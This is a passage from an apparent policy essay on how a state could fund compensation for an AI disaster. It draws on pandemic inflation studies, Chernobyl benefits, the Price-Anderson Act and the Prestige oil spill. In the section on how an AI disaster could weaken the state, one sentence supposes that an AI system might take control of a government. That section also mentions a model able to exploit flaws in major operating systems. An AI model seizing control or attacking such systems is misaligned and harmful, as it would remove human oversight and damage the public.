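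The need for cash seems the better explanation for those eight days in March, since rates fell again as Congress was approving large new spending. Lustig would answer that the Fed's purchases hid the warning, though he accepts that both problems can occur at once. Either way, the Fed could buy freely because inflation was below its 2% target.

The Bank of England had much less freedom in September 2022. Inflation was already high, and the Bank was raising interest rates and preparing to sell gilts. The government then announced large tax cuts without a plan to pay for them. Gilt prices fell so fast that pension funds, which had borrowed against their gilts, had to sell some to raise cash, which pushed prices down further. The Bank bought gilts for about two weeks to stop the fall. It could have created as many pounds as it liked, but unlimited buying would have undermined its attempt to reduce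 inflation. The government soon dropped most of the tax cuts.

How much a central bank could help a government finance a large AI payout would depend heavily on inflation at the time. If inflation were low, the bank could buy large amounts of government bonds, as central banks did in 2020, but high inflation might force the government to raise taxes or cut spending within weeks of the disaster.

### How much of the inflation came from government support

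The US relief laws coincided with supply problems. Factories closed, ships waited outside ports, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised energy and food prices. Economists disagree about how much of the inflation came from the relief laws and how much from the supply problems, partly because they use the word "cause" differently.

In *What Caused the U.S. Pandemic-Era Inflation?*, Bernanke and Blanchard (2023) used four equations, for wages, prices, and short-run and long-run inflation expectations, to calculate how inflation responded to energy prices, food prices, shortages and the number of job vacancies per unemployed person. They measured shortages by how often Americans searched Google for the word "shortage". Shortages contributed most to inflation in the spring of 2021, and energy prices accounted for much of its increase from late 2021 to mid-2022. The tight labor market contributed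 little at first. The result also held in the version they published in 2025.

This does not clear the relief laws of blame, because Bernanke and Blanchard trace the inflation largely to strong demand, which they attribute to easy fiscal and monetary policy, pandemic savings and the reopening of the economy. The car market shows how a shortage and strong demand can raise prices together. A lack of computer chips cut US vehicle production by about a quarter between July 2020 and the fall of 2021, while buyers emptied dealers' lots. The model attributes the resulting price increase to a shortage, even if relief checks helped people afford the cars. In *Shock Accounting*, the economist John Cochrane rejects this kind of accounting for much the same reason and argues that the central cause was trillions of dollars in government checks with no plan to pay for them.

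Other studies try to isolate the effect of the relief spending. *Why Is U.S. Inflation Higher than in Other Countries?* (Jordà, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compares the United States with nine other rich countries. All had supply problems, but American households received much more relief. By the end of 2021, inflation excluding food and energy had risen from below 2% to above 4% in the United States, and from about 1% to 2.5% in the other countries. The paper estimates that the relief added about 3 percentage points to US inflation, though this figure is very uncertain because the period was so short. It adds that the economy might have fallen into deflation without the relief.

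*Do Deficits Cause Inflation?* (Hazell and Hobler, 2025) separates the two causes using the two Georgia runoff elections that decided control of the US Senate in January 2021. The median investment bank gave the Democrats a 50% chance of winning both seats, and expected $900 billion of stimulus if they did and none if they didn't. Their victory therefore raised expected stimulus by $450 billion, or 2.1% of GDP, within days, while supply chains hardly changed. The change in the market price of protection against inflation implied that the victory would raise consumer prices by 0.39% after two years, or about 0.19% for each 1% of GDP in stimulus.

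Congress passed stimulus worth 13% of GDP in the winter of 2020–21. Hazell and Hobler's estimate of how much deficits raise prices implies that this stimulus raised them by 2.5%, about a third of the inflation of 2021 and 2022. By the same estimate, the CARES Act of March 2020 would have added another 1.8%. The estimate relies heavily on one event, the Georgia Senate runoffs of January 5, 2021. A mob attacked the Capitol the next day, which could have distorted the result, but Hazell and Hobler found no sign that it did.

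*Are Fiscal Transfers Inflationary?* (Arias, Rubio-Ramírez and Shin, 2026) reaches a similar figure by a different method. It estimates how government payments to individuals have affected the economy since the 1950s, then applies the results to the pandemic. The payments raised the price level by about 5% by the end of 2021, but supply problems were the larger cause of inflation overall. Without the payments, output per person would have fallen by more than 20%, close to the fall in the Great Depression.

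Studies that only separate demand from supply tend to attribute most of the inflation to demand. Dupor and Hogan (2025), in *Was the Post-Lockdown Inflation Surge Mainly Supply Driven?*, attribute 33% of above-trend inflation after the lockdowns to supply, compared with 75% after the 1973 oil embargo. The San Francisco Fed's *Demand versus Supply* (2025) also finds that demand dominated, and Beckworth and Horan (2025), in *How Much Did Macroeconomic Policy Matter?*, think demand explains most of the inflation. But demand also depends on interest rates and savings, so these results don't measure the effect of relief spending. The narrower studies of relief spending are a better guide, and they suggest that it raised US prices by a few percent.

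At Hazell and Hobler's ratio, a $1 trillion payout under the example indemnity would raise prices by about 0.6% over two years, and paying the full $5 trillion loss would raise them by about 2.9%. These figures are probably too low for a disaster that destroys infrastructure. If output fell by 5% and total spending stayed the same, prices would rise by about 5% even before the state paid anyone.

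Inflation also depends on how the central bank responds. Hazell and Hobler found that short-term interest rates did not move after the Georgia vote, so investors didn't expect the Fed to counteract the stimulus. In *Fiscal shocks, inflation and the Lucas Critique*, Sumner expects that the Fed would offset a similar program today because it has seen what happened in 2021. Offsetting the program would protect the value of victims' awards but hurt the economy. In *The drivers of post-pandemic inflation*, Giannone and Primiceri (2024) estimate that keeping euro-area inflation near 2% would have left economic activity in 2024 about 5% lower. Higher interest rates would also add to the cost of the public debt.

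### Three theories of the limit

In 1981 the economists Thomas Sargent and Neil Wallace argued that a central bank can't control inflation indefinitely if the government refuses to control its deficits. Suppose investors won't hold US debt above 100% of GDP. With 5% interest, 4% growth and the 2026 primary deficit, the debt would pass that limit by 3.9% of GDP in a year, and the central bank would have to cover the excess by creating money. If the bank refused for a few years while investors were still willing to lend, the debt would grow and the bank would have to create more money later. The argument assumes that the government never gives in, but the British government did in 2022.

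The *fiscal theory of the price level* doesn't need the central bank to print anything. It starts from an equation in which *B* is the government's debt in dollars and *P* is the price level:

*B* / *P* = present value of future primary surpluses

If people expect surpluses worth $32 trillion, they will hold $32 trillion of debt at today's prices. If the state then pays out $1 trillion and nobody expects later taxes to cover it, the surpluses are worth only $31 trillion. Bondholders try to exchange their bonds for goods, and prices rise by about 3%, until the real value of the debt matches that of the expected surpluses. The United States currently runs large primary deficits, so for the theory to hold there, investors would have to be counting on surpluses that no politician has proposed.

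Barro and Bianchi (2023), in *Fiscal Influences on Inflation in OECD Countries, 2020-2022*, tested the theory on 37 countries. Inflation reduces the real value of debt more when the debt is large and its interest rate is fixed for a long time. They therefore expected that

extra inflation per year ≈ η × *s* / (*b* × *m*)

where *s* is the total increase in spending and *b* is the debt, both as shares of GDP, *m* is the average number of years until the debt comes due, and η is the share of the spending that inflation pays for. They estimated η at 40% to 50%, with taxes and spending cuts covering the rest. In Barro and Bianchi's latest version, which extends to 2023, the share is about 80%. The new version also leaves out the spending increases of 2022, which would tend to raise the estimate. A result that nearly doubles after such changes isn't very precise, and the model assumes that the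 spending had no effect on output, which is hard to reconcile with what Arias and colleagues found.

Still, the formula helps show what limits this way of paying. With η at 80%, debt at 100% of GDP and an average maturity of five years (an invented figure), a $1 trillion payout would mean about 0.5 points of extra inflation a year for ten years. If the average maturity were half as long, it would mean about 1 point a year for five years. Lustig notes that the US Treasury has been moving toward shorter-term debt, so inflation would now erode less of it before lenders could demand higher rates.

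Supporters of modern monetary theory argue that a government with its own currency spends by creating money, and that taxes and bond sales only withdraw money afterwards. In their view, revenue never limits what the government can spend, and the only limit is the supply of workers, materials and equipment. When spending exceeds that supply, they would rather raise taxes or ration goods than rely on higher interest rates. Critics doubt that legislators would raise taxes in time, and the US record on deficits supports that doubt.

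All three theories imply that the United States can't run out of dollars, and that prices rise if the government keeps adding spending that the economy can't match with goods. They differ on the warning signs. Supporters of modern monetary theory look for shortages of real resources, while the fiscal theory predicts that inflation can start even when factories are idle if people stop expecting future taxes. This difference would hardly matter after a disaster that destroyed both power plants and tax revenue.

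### Inflation as a partial default

In slides on their research, Barro and Bianchi call unexpected inflation "akin to partial debt default". The government pays every dollar it owes, but the dollars buy less. *Are Government Bonds Safe in Times of War and Pandemic?*, by Jiang, Lustig and colleagues, covers three centuries of British and American debt. Over four years of war, surprise inflation and policies that held down interest rates left bondholders' returns a cumulative 30% behind economic growth. The Fed, for example, kept long-term rates at or below 2.5% from 1942 to 1951. According to Lustig, inflation reached 14% in 1947. With inflation at that rate, a saver earning 2.5% would lose about 10% of the money's purchasing power in a year.

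Barro and Bianchi cite an idea from Robert Lucas and Nancy Stokey that inflation can be an efficient way to pay for a rare emergency, because it spreads the cost without a sudden tax increase. Lustig objects that holding interest rates down is a hidden tax that falls mainly on poor, young and less financially sophisticated households, who keep their savings in bank deposits. Disaster victims waiting for compensation would be in the same position, since they too would be owed a fixed number of dollars.

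### What a $100,000 award would buy

Suppose a victim is awarded $100,000 in five equal payments, one at the end of each year. If the award is *indexed*, the payments rise with consumer prices. The table shows purchasing power in dollars as valued on the day of the award and ignores any interest for the delay.

| Award | Inflation | Cash the state pays | What the payments buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 2% | $100,000 | $94,269 |
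| Fixed | 10% | $100,000 | $75,816 |
| Indexed | 2% | $106,162 | $100,000 |
| Indexed | 10% | $134,312 | $100,000 |

If awards totaling $1 trillion were fixed in dollars, victims would lose $242 billion of purchasing power at 10% inflation without any official breaking the law. Courts would probably treat the debt as fully paid. Indexing the awards would prevent the loss but raise the cash bill to $1.34 trillion. If the state borrowed the difference and the central bank bought the bonds, the extra spending could push prices up further, which would increase the next payment.

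Congress could also cancel the indexing, as it cancelled the gold clause in John Perry's bond, so an indexed award should be a contract right that entitles the recipient to damages if a later law changes the formula.

The choice of index matters for people with lasting injuries. If consumer prices rise by 10% a year and nursing care costs by 15%, the fifth payment indexed to consumer prices will be $32,210, but care that cost $20,000 at the start will cost $40,227. An index of medical costs would protect these victims better.

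A state cannot pay foreign victims in cheaper money if their claims are in their own currency. Suppose a German hospital has a €100,000 claim when a euro costs $1.10, so the state owes $110,000. If the dollar then loses a fifth of its value against the euro, the bill rises to $137,500. If the claim were fixed in dollars instead, the hospital would receive only €80,000. A weaker dollar would also raise the cost of foreign equipment the state bought to replace what the disaster had destroyed.

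More money may not help when the goods don't exist. If 10,000 injured people need a treatment and hospitals can provide only 6,000 courses this year, larger awards will raise the price without increasing the number of people treated. Over time the high price may attract more suppliers, but training a nurse or building a large power transformer can take years. For such losses, the state would have to stockpile equipment, arrange help from abroad or decide who gets treated first.

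## Chernobyl: a disaster that weakened the state that owed compensation

In April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine and spread radioactive material over parts of Ukraine, Belarus and Russia. The Soviet Union issued its own currency, so it could always pay compensation in rubles. But by the end of 1991 it had dissolved, and the three newly independent countries owed benefits to millions of people during an economic collapse.

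### A promise to seven million people

Soviet leaders approved the first compensation 11 days after the explosion. Plant workers got higher pay, and evacuees got insurance money for their houses and grants of up to 4,000 rubles each, according to Tykhyi's *Chernobyl Sufferers in Ukraine and Their Social Problems*. The insurance money was worth only a fraction of what they had left behind. But the government could still command labor and materials, and it built more than 11,000 houses for rural evacuees.

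After two years, Moscow began shifting the cost to Ukraine. Hundreds of candidates campaigned on Chernobyl in Ukraine's 1990 parliamentary election, and the new parliament passed benefit laws and a special tax to help pay for them. The promises grew even though, as Tykhyi notes, everyone knew by then that the central Soviet treasury was empty.

Clean-up workers, evacuees and people living in contaminated areas all qualified for benefits, including in areas where radiation was close to natural levels elsewhere in Europe. By the late 1990s, Belarusian and Russian law listed more than seventy kinds of benefit. By the mid-2000s, about 7 million people in Belarus, Russia and Ukraine were entitled to some of these benefits, according to a report the International Atomic Energy Agency published for the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the three governments.

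Belarus had the heaviest burden relative to its budget:

| | 1991 | 1992 | 1994 | 1995 | 1997 | 2000 | 2002 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl spending, % of Belarus's budget | 22.3% | 16.8% | 9.6% | 6.9% | 10.9% | 6.6% | 6.1% | about 3% |

The 2020 figure comes from BelTA's *Belarus spends heavily on Chernobyl programs* (2020) and covers only the central budget, so it may not be fully comparable. Ukraine was still spending 5% to 7% of its budget on Chernobyl almost twenty years after the accident. The Forum called the cost an "unsustainable fiscal burden" in a passage that GreenFacts reprints.

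### How the benefits lost their value

Ukraine's Chernobyl spending fell from $939 million in 1997 to $333 million in 2000, while the number of people the country classed as permanently disabled by the accident rose from 64,500 in 1997 to 91,219 in 2001. Some of the increase probably came from illnesses that developed slowly, but the IAEA also notes that registering as a victim became the only way many people could get an income or medicine. The economic crisis therefore increased the number of claims while reducing the money available to pay them.

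Inflation cut the value of the payments without any vote to reduce them. By the early 2000s, a Belarusian allowance for buying uncontaminated food was worth about $1.50 a month. The IAEA said many payments had become "meaningless" to family incomes, yet together they cost the state a lot because so many people received them.

Governments also provided less than the law required. Belarusian law entitled people to about 700,000 months of free health holidays a year, but the state could provide only about 300,000. In Ukraine, the Chernobyl fund at first received 70% of what the law called for, but by 2008 the program received only 7%, according to Kostyuk's account of the Berezne district. Spending on medicine that year was 2.5 million hryvnias instead of 42 million.

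In June 2025 Ukraine still owed some Chernobyl victims more than 17.6 billion hryvnias (roughly $420 million) in pension payments that courts had awarded them, according to the Ukrainian news site 112.ua. The government pays these debts as its budget allows, and it is now also fighting a war.

### What Chernobyl did and did not cause

Yuri Scherbak, a Ukrainian ambassador, argues in *Chornobyl's Legacy for the 21st Century* that the end of the Soviet Union "began from Chernobyl" because the accident destroyed public trust in the government. Tykhyi agrees that the accident played an important role in the economic crisis, but also blames the war in Afghanistan, the arms race and a steep fall in the price of oil, one of the Soviet Union's main exports. National independence movements also used Chernobyl as a safe subject for protest. No one can say how long the Soviet Union would have lasted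 without the accident.

The IAEA attributes much of the 1990s poverty in the region around Chernobyl to the breakdown of Soviet trade, the move to a market economy and Russia's 1998 currency crisis. Much of the victims' loss therefore came from an ordinary risk of long-term promises, which is that a state may become poor for unrelated reasons before it has finished paying.

Belarus shows more clearly how a disaster can weaken the state that has to pay for it. The accident took some of its best farmland out of use, which hurt the whole economy, and led it to cancel its nuclear power program. The government estimated the country's losses over 30 years at $235 billion, but that figure is very uncertain because Soviet prices were not market prices and exchange rates later fluctuated sharply.

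### What Anatoliy Burdov received

The Soviet military called up Anatoliy Burdov on October 1, 1986, and he worked at the Chernobyl site until January 11, 1987. In 1991, after experts linked his poor health to this work, he was awarded compensation. When the money didn't arrive, he sued the welfare office in the Russian city of Shakhty. He won in 1997, 1999 and 2000, but officials kept replying that the office had no money.

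In March 2000 Burdov complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which hears cases against countries that have joined the European Convention on Human Rights. The Russian finance ministry decided to pay only after the court notified the government of his complaint. He received 113,040 rubles on March 5, 2001. Less than half of that was the original debt, and the rest was a penalty for late payment and an adjustment for inflation.

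Burdov continued the case because the payment didn't make up for the years of delay. In *Case of Burdov v. Russia* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that a state cannot cite "lack of funds as an excuse" for not paying a court award. Special circumstances might justify some delay, but not one that made the right to a court ruling worthless. The ruling was the court's first judgment against Russia, according to ECHR Blog's *Pilot Judgment on Russian Non-Enforcement* (2009). Burdov had asked for $300,000 for his distress. The court awarded him €3,000, which Russia paid on July 16, 2002.

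Russia then fell behind on its payments again. The table shows the main lump sums he won in Russian courts, many of which compensated him for earlier delays or underpayments.

| Date of the Russian court order | Rubles paid | Date of payment |
|---|---|---|
| March 1997, May 1999 and March 2000 | 113,040 | March 2001 |
| April 2003 | 15,985 | August 2005 |
| December 2003 | 108,252 | October 2006 |
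| March 2006 | 67,941, then 9,112 | November 2006 and August 2007 |
| May 2007 | 188,566 | December 2007 |
| August 2007 | 225,822 | December 2007 |

Burdov returned to the European Court of Human Rights, which awarded him another €6,000 in January 2009. By then the court had issued about 200 judgments on unpaid or late court awards in Russia and had about 700 similar cases waiting, according to its judgment in *Case of Burdov v. Russia (No. 2)* (2009). The court gave Russia six months to create an effective way for people to get redress at home. The governments supervising the judgments closed their review of the state's unpaid money awards in 2016, satisfied that Russia had taken the required measures, according to the Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/ResDH(2016)268* (2016).

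International pressure led Russia to pay 2.85 billion rubles of arrears to Chernobyl victims between January and October 2002. For all of 2000, it had budgeted only 800 million rubles for former clean-up workers, according to a later decision of the European Court of Human Rights. The two figures are only roughly comparable, and the Russian economy was recovering, but they suggest that the earlier shortage was partly due to the government's priorities.

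A foreign court has less power over a state that has no money or no longer accepts its authority. Even in Russia, bailiffs reported in 2004 that they couldn't enforce one of Burdov's awards because the law didn't let them seize the welfare department's property. Russia left the human rights convention in September 2022, so people can't take newer complaints to the European court.

### What wrong-way risk does to the example indemnity

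The expected cost so far ignores wrong-way risk, the danger that a guarantor is weakest when people call on its guarantee. To include it, multiply each promised payout by the share that the state could actually pay:

real expected payout = Σ (*p* × *L* × *s*)

Here *p* is the probability of a disaster in a given year, *L* is the promised payout, *s* is the share of it the state can pay, and Σ means a sum over all the disasters. Suppose the state can pay 100%, 90% and 30% of its promise after the example indemnity's three disasters (these shares are invented).

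| Total loss | Chance per year | State promises | Share it can pay | State pays | Real expected payout per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 1% | $30 billion | 100% | $30 billion | $0.30 billion |
| $500 billion | 0.1% | $480 billion | 90% | $432 billion | $0.43 billion |
| $5 trillion | 0.01% | $1 trillion | 30% | $300 billion | $0.03 billion |

The expected payout falls by only 13%, from $0.88 billion a year to about $0.76 billion, but victims of the worst disaster receive just 30% of what the state promised. Even with the developers' $20 billion, they recover 6.4% of their losses. If the state paid them nothing, the expected payout would still be $0.73 billion a year, so the failure would barely show in a budget estimate.

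An average of the state's reliability would also be misleading. When disasters are weighted by how often they happen, the state pays an average of 98.5% of what it promised. Multiplying $0.88 billion by 98.5% gives $0.87 billion, which is too high because the state fails when it owes the most.

The United States could almost certainly borrow $1 trillion under present conditions. A 30% share therefore makes sense only if the disaster damages the state itself, its economy or its ability to pay.

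### How an AI disaster could weaken the state

#### Tax revenue and markets

A government taxes AI companies and their employees, suppliers and shareholders. Suppose a tenth of the $5.40 trillion that the US government collected in fiscal 2026 depended on AI, and a disaster halved that part. The government would lose $270 billion a year. Nobody has published a good estimate of the real share, but it is probably growing, since business spending on the most advanced AI rose by more than 300% in 2025, according to Trout and colleagues.

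Share prices can fall sharply even without an AI disaster. In 2022 the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell about 33%, and the main index of US chip stocks fell about 36%. The effect on tax revenue comes later, because investors pay tax on gains only after they sell.

Investors who sell shares in a crisis often buy US government bonds, which would make it cheaper for the United States to borrow. A small country that hosts a large AI developer couldn't count on this, and might lose its biggest taxpayer and its access to cheap loans at the same time.

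A government that depends on an industry can also be less willing to admit that the industry is dangerous. Scherbak, citing the nuclear expert Mykola Karpan, writes that Soviet leaders concluded in July 1986 that the reactor's failure was the main cause of the explosion. In public they blamed the staff, because they feared having to shut down similar reactors. A government that relied on AI companies for revenue would have a similar reason to keep a faulty model in use.

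#### Payment systems and records

A state may have the money to compensate victims but be unable to deliver it. Trout and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. An attacker with such a tool could damage the banks, tax systems and hospital records that a compensation scheme would rely on. The US pandemic payments went out quickly because those systems were working.

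Chernobyl shows that missing records can cause trouble for a long time. Nobody knows exactly how many people worked on the clean-up. Tykhyi cites estimates of about 600,000 workers from all 15 Soviet republics, and even less is known about the radiation doses they received. In June 1986 the government ordered officials to keep data on the accident, the workers' doses and the victims' treatment secret. Weak records can also allow false claims. 112.ua reports that some people have won Chernobyl payments without living in the contaminated areas, and dozens have registered at a single house.

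Governments could reduce this risk cheaply by keeping offline copies of population, property and medical records, and by practicing payments without the usual computer networks.

#### Loss of government function

Courts, ministries and legislatures also have to keep working. In the worst case, an AI system or a group using one might take control of the government, and the new rulers might not recognize the old government's debts. A less extreme crisis could close the claims office for a year or split responsibility between national and regional governments.

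The Soviet Union's promises survived its collapse because the successor states chose to take them on, but payment then depended on where a victim lived. An AI indemnity could state which institution takes over if the claims office stops working, but no contract can guarantee that a future regime will honor the promise.

### When no one is left to pay

The share that the state can pay falls to zero in an existential disaster, one that kills everyone or permanently destroys civilization. Trout (2024) remarks in a footnote to *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that governments, too, are judgment-proof against such risks. Although a government has much more money than a developer, neither can compensate people who no longer exist.

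An advance fee can still be useful because it affects what developers do before a disaster. Trout would charge it for each training run above a certain size, so a developer would pay for the risk whether or not a disaster happens. Trout contrasts this with the fees for the US nuclear indemnity, which depended only on a plant's maximum power and so gave its operator no financial reason to run it more safely.

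Such a fee has to be based on the expected harm rather than the state's expected payout. In the example, the $5 trillion disaster causes an expected $500 million of damage a year, but the state's expected payout is only $30 million after accounting for wrong-way risk. A fee based on payouts would fall as the disaster grew more destructive, and would be zero for human extinction.

A fee based on expected harm depends heavily on the estimated probability of catastrophe. A government might value each of 8 billion lives at $1 million, far below the values rich countries use. If AI development had a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction each year, the fee would be $8 billion a year. At one in ten thousand, it would be $800 billion. Experts' estimates differ by much more than this factor of 100. Trout's survey could combine their opinions but couldn't show which were right. If the higher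 estimate is anywhere near correct, stopping the dangerous work makes more sense than charging for it.

Trout would spend the money on safety research through *quadratic financing*, which gives more public money to projects with many backers. Under the standard formula, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its private contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, the project receives (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $16 million, of which $12 million is public money, whereas a project with a single $4 million contribution receives no public money. The formula rewards research that helps the whole industry, but companies could exploit it by secretly funding each other's projects, so Trout says the government would need defenses against collusion.

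### Protecting the state's ability to pay

Foreign reserves would protect a small state against a collapse of its own currency. Suppose a country with a GDP of $500 billion held $30 billion in foreign government bonds, enough to cover its payout in the example's most likely disaster. If it borrowed the money at 5% and earned 3% on the bonds, the reserve would cost $600 million a year, about two-thirds of the indemnity's expected cost. After the largest disaster, the reserve would cover only 3% of the promised $1 trillion.

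A state could also choose assets that don't lose value when AI companies do, such as *put options*, contracts that pay out when share prices fall. These could have made money in 2022 without any AI disaster, and might pay nothing after a disaster that didn't lower share prices. The bank that sold them might fail in a catastrophe. Foreign bonds or gold would be simpler, but the choice of assets matters less than the size of the fund. After ten years of premiums, the example's fund would hold about $10 billion, so avoiding a 50% loss on its investments would save $5 billion, or 0.5% of the largest payout.

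Other states could promise to pay part of the compensation, as some do under nuclear treaties. If the home state could pay only 30% of the promised amount after the worst disaster and its partners added another 40%, victims would receive 70%. The Soviet republics shared costs similarly at first, and eight of them helped build the city of Slavutych for the plant's workers, but that arrangement ended when the republics separated. A group of states sharing the cost of AI disasters would face a further problem if they all relied on the same few models, because one defect could damage every member at once.

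Prevention is the only remedy that still helps when nobody can pay compensation. Halving the chance of the $5 trillion disaster would avoid an expected $250 million of damage a year. Raising the share of compensation the state can pay from 30% to 100% would give victims an expected $70 million more a year but save no lives. A safety program that halved the risk for $100 million a year would therefore be well worth buying. But a budget office that counted only the state's expected payments would record a saving of $15 million a year.

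## Price-Anderson and the Prestige spill: sharing out a fund that is too small

After Chernobyl, victims received whatever part of their benefits each year's budget allowed. A scheme that caps total compensation can instead specify in advance how to divide the money if claims exceed the cap. The Price-Anderson Act, which governs compensation for nuclear accidents in the United States, has detailed rules for a shortage, but no accident has yet caused one. After the tanker *Prestige* spilled oil in 2002, the international fund that compensates victims of such spills did not have enough to cover the claims, and it eventually paid about 15 cents for each euro of loss.

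### What the nuclear industry pays, and what Congress doesn't

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to protect the public and to encourage private companies to build nuclear plants. The table shows who pays after an accident at a commercial nuclear power plant. The amounts come from the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, last revised in July 2025 by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants.

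| Layer | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $500 million per site | the plant's insurers |
| Industry pool | about $15 billion | owners of 95 reactors, up to $158 million for each |
| Surcharge if claims exceed both | about $0.75 billion | the same owners, up to $7.9 million per reactor |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | no fixed amount | nobody, unless Congress votes the money |

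American Nuclear Insurers, the only pool that sells the first layer, also gives a maximum of $500 million per site on its *Insurance* page. The second layer is what the Congressional Research Service (2025) calls a self-insurance system, which reactor owners pay into only after an accident. The Act limits the yearly charge to $15 million per reactor before inflation, or roughly $25 million now if it has risen in step with the total charge per reactor. At that rate the pool would collect about $2.4 billion a year and take more than six years to fill. If victims need the money sooner, the NRC has to ask Congress for it or, where an appropriation act allows, borrow from the Treasury. The owners later repay the advance with interest.

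Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, the Price-Anderson Act caps the combined liability of everyone responsible for a commercial reactor accident at the amount the industry itself provides. For these reactors, the Act contains no further layer of government money, although some AI proposals that borrow its structure, including Henson's, describe one.

The federal government used to indemnify commercial reactors under the Price-Anderson Act. In 1957 it promised up to $500 million on top of about $60 million in private insurance. In 1975 Congress added an industry pool but left the ceiling at $560 million, so the pool began to replace federal money. The federal share had fallen to $105 million by 1978, and it disappeared as more reactors joined. The government still indemnifies university reactors and the Energy Department's contractors, among others. The contractors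 are covered up to $10 billion, before adjustment for inflation.

An AI law that copied the current Price-Anderson Act would therefore be much less generous than the example indemnity. Victims of the $5 trillion disaster would share only the developers' $20 billion, or 0.4 cents per dollar of loss. Under the example indemnity, the state would add $1 trillion and they would get 20.4 cents per dollar.

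Congress has promised that if damages exceed the nuclear liability ceiling, it "will thoroughly review the particular incident" and take whatever action it finds necessary for full and prompt compensation. Once a court finds that liability may exceed the ceiling, the president has 90 days to send Congress an estimate of the excess, possible sources of money (including new taxes) and at least one plan for paying all valid claims. The Senate then has 60 days to pass a resolution approving a plan. Senators can force the resolution out of committee after 20 days, and the Act limits debate to ten hours, so a plan would probably get a vote, though it might not get a majority.

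Victims could hardly sue to enforce this promise, because the provision contains no amount that a court could award. The unpaid health insurers won their case because a statute required payments under a formula.

### Why the Supreme Court accepted the ceiling

In 1973 an environmental group, a labor union and 40 people living near two planned Duke Power plants in the Carolinas sued to overturn the Act's liability ceiling. A federal district court ruled for them in 1977. According to Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1977), the court held that the Act allowed property to be destroyed without compensation and irrationally placed the cost of accidents on a few citizens. The judge also thought that the limit encouraged carelessness and gave victims nothing in return for their right to sue.

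In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the lower court's decision in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group*. No justice dissented, though three agreed only with the result. Chief Justice Burger treated the ceiling on liability as ordinary economic regulation, which courts overturn only if it is arbitrary or irrational. He found it rational because companies had told Congress they would leave the nuclear business if their liability were not limited.

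The amount was harder to defend, and Burger admitted that any figure would be arbitrary in a sense, because nobody could know how much damage an accident might do. He accepted $560 million partly because experts thought a larger accident extremely unlikely, and partly because Congress had committed itself to act if one happened.

Burger relied on the same commitment to answer the complaint that victims got nothing in return. Without the Act, they would have to sue a utility that might run out of money after paying the first few winners. He quoted the NRC chairman's remark that "it is collecting a judgment, not filing a lawsuit, that counts." Under the Act, victims had a guaranteed fund, didn't have to prove fault, and could expect Congress to consider further help.

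So the commitment supported both main parts of the ruling, although the Court never considered whether anyone could enforce it. The ceiling might well have survived without it, since the test for economic regulation is lenient and Burger doubted that the Constitution required any substitute for the right to sue. But a legislature that copied the ceiling without the commitment would have a weaker legal defense. The Court also did not decide whether victims could claim that the government had taken their property without compensation, in violation of the Fifth Amendment. The commitment's 1975 wording referred to protecting the public, and Congress strengthened it in 1988 by adding the goal of full and prompt compensation.

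Burger's argument that the liability ceiling wouldn't encourage carelessness would be difficult to reuse for AI. He pointed out that the ceiling didn't weaken the licensing process, and that the utility would probably suffer the largest loss from an accident and might go bankrupt. A reactor accident can destroy the operator's own plant, but an AI disaster could leave the developer's data centers and models undamaged. An AI scheme without strict licensing would also lack the safeguard that licensing provides for reactors.

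### The Act's rules for a shortage

Any interested party can ask the federal district court where the accident happened to decide whether claims might exceed the ceiling. If the court finds that they might, insurers and other payers can distribute no more than 15% of the ceiling, currently about $2.4 billion, without its permission. The court can allow more only if the payments follow an approved distribution plan or are unlikely to interfere with one.

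The NRC must propose a plan, and insurers and victims may propose their own. A plan has to divide the money among injuries, property damage and illnesses that may appear later, and set priorities where fairness requires them. The court can rewrite a proposed plan or adopt a different one. It can also stop the payment of other courts' judgments, so a victim can't collect before others by winning sooner in another court.

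The reserve for late illnesses matters because a cancer caused by radiation may take decades to develop. After a serious accident, the Act also lets the NRC make companies waive the defense that a victim sued too late, if the victim sues within three years of discovering the injury and its cause. Until 1988, the waiver covered only suits filed within 20 years of the accident. An AI scheme would need similar rules for an engineered disease with delayed effects.

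The Act still doesn't set a priority between injury and property claims, so people living near a reactor can't know in advance which would be paid first. It also limits the total of the early payments without specifying who should receive them, so the first 15% could go to whoever files first.

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a year after *Duke Power*, tested the system only in the easier case, where there was enough money for everyone. Adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families and asked them to return what they didn't need, and some did. Insurers eventually paid about $71 million of the $140 million then available in the first layer. Even so, the last lawsuit didn't end until 2003, 24 years after the accident.

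### How the Prestige claimants shared €171.5 million

The *Prestige* began leaking heavy fuel oil off northwestern Spain on November 13, 2002. Six days later it broke in two and sank. About 63,200 tonnes of oil polluted the coasts of Spain, France and Portugal. Under two international conventions, the shipowner's insurer owed up to €22.8 million, and a fund that governments run with the oil industry's money brought the total to €171.5 million, according to IOPC Funds' *Siniestros que afectan a los FIDAC* (2025). (IOPC stands for International Oil Pollution Compensation.)

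The fund had to choose a rate of payment before anyone knew how large the claims would be. Its director recommended paying 15% of each loss its experts had assessed. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Prestige payments limited* reported that France's environment minister called the decision premature on television.

The caution was reasonable because a 50% rate would have exhausted the fund after €343 million of losses, leaving nothing for other claimants. A low rate can be raised later, but it is much harder to recover money from a fishing crew that has already spent it. After the *Erika* spill off France, the fund increased payments from 80% to 100% once the total became clearer, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Fund agrees to pay 100% of Erika claims*.

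The Spanish government's claim rose from €579 million to €662.5 million. At that stage the fund's director estimated that at least €303 million of the damage in Spain qualified for compensation. By 2016 the fund had paid the government about €114 million, subject to a bank guarantee.

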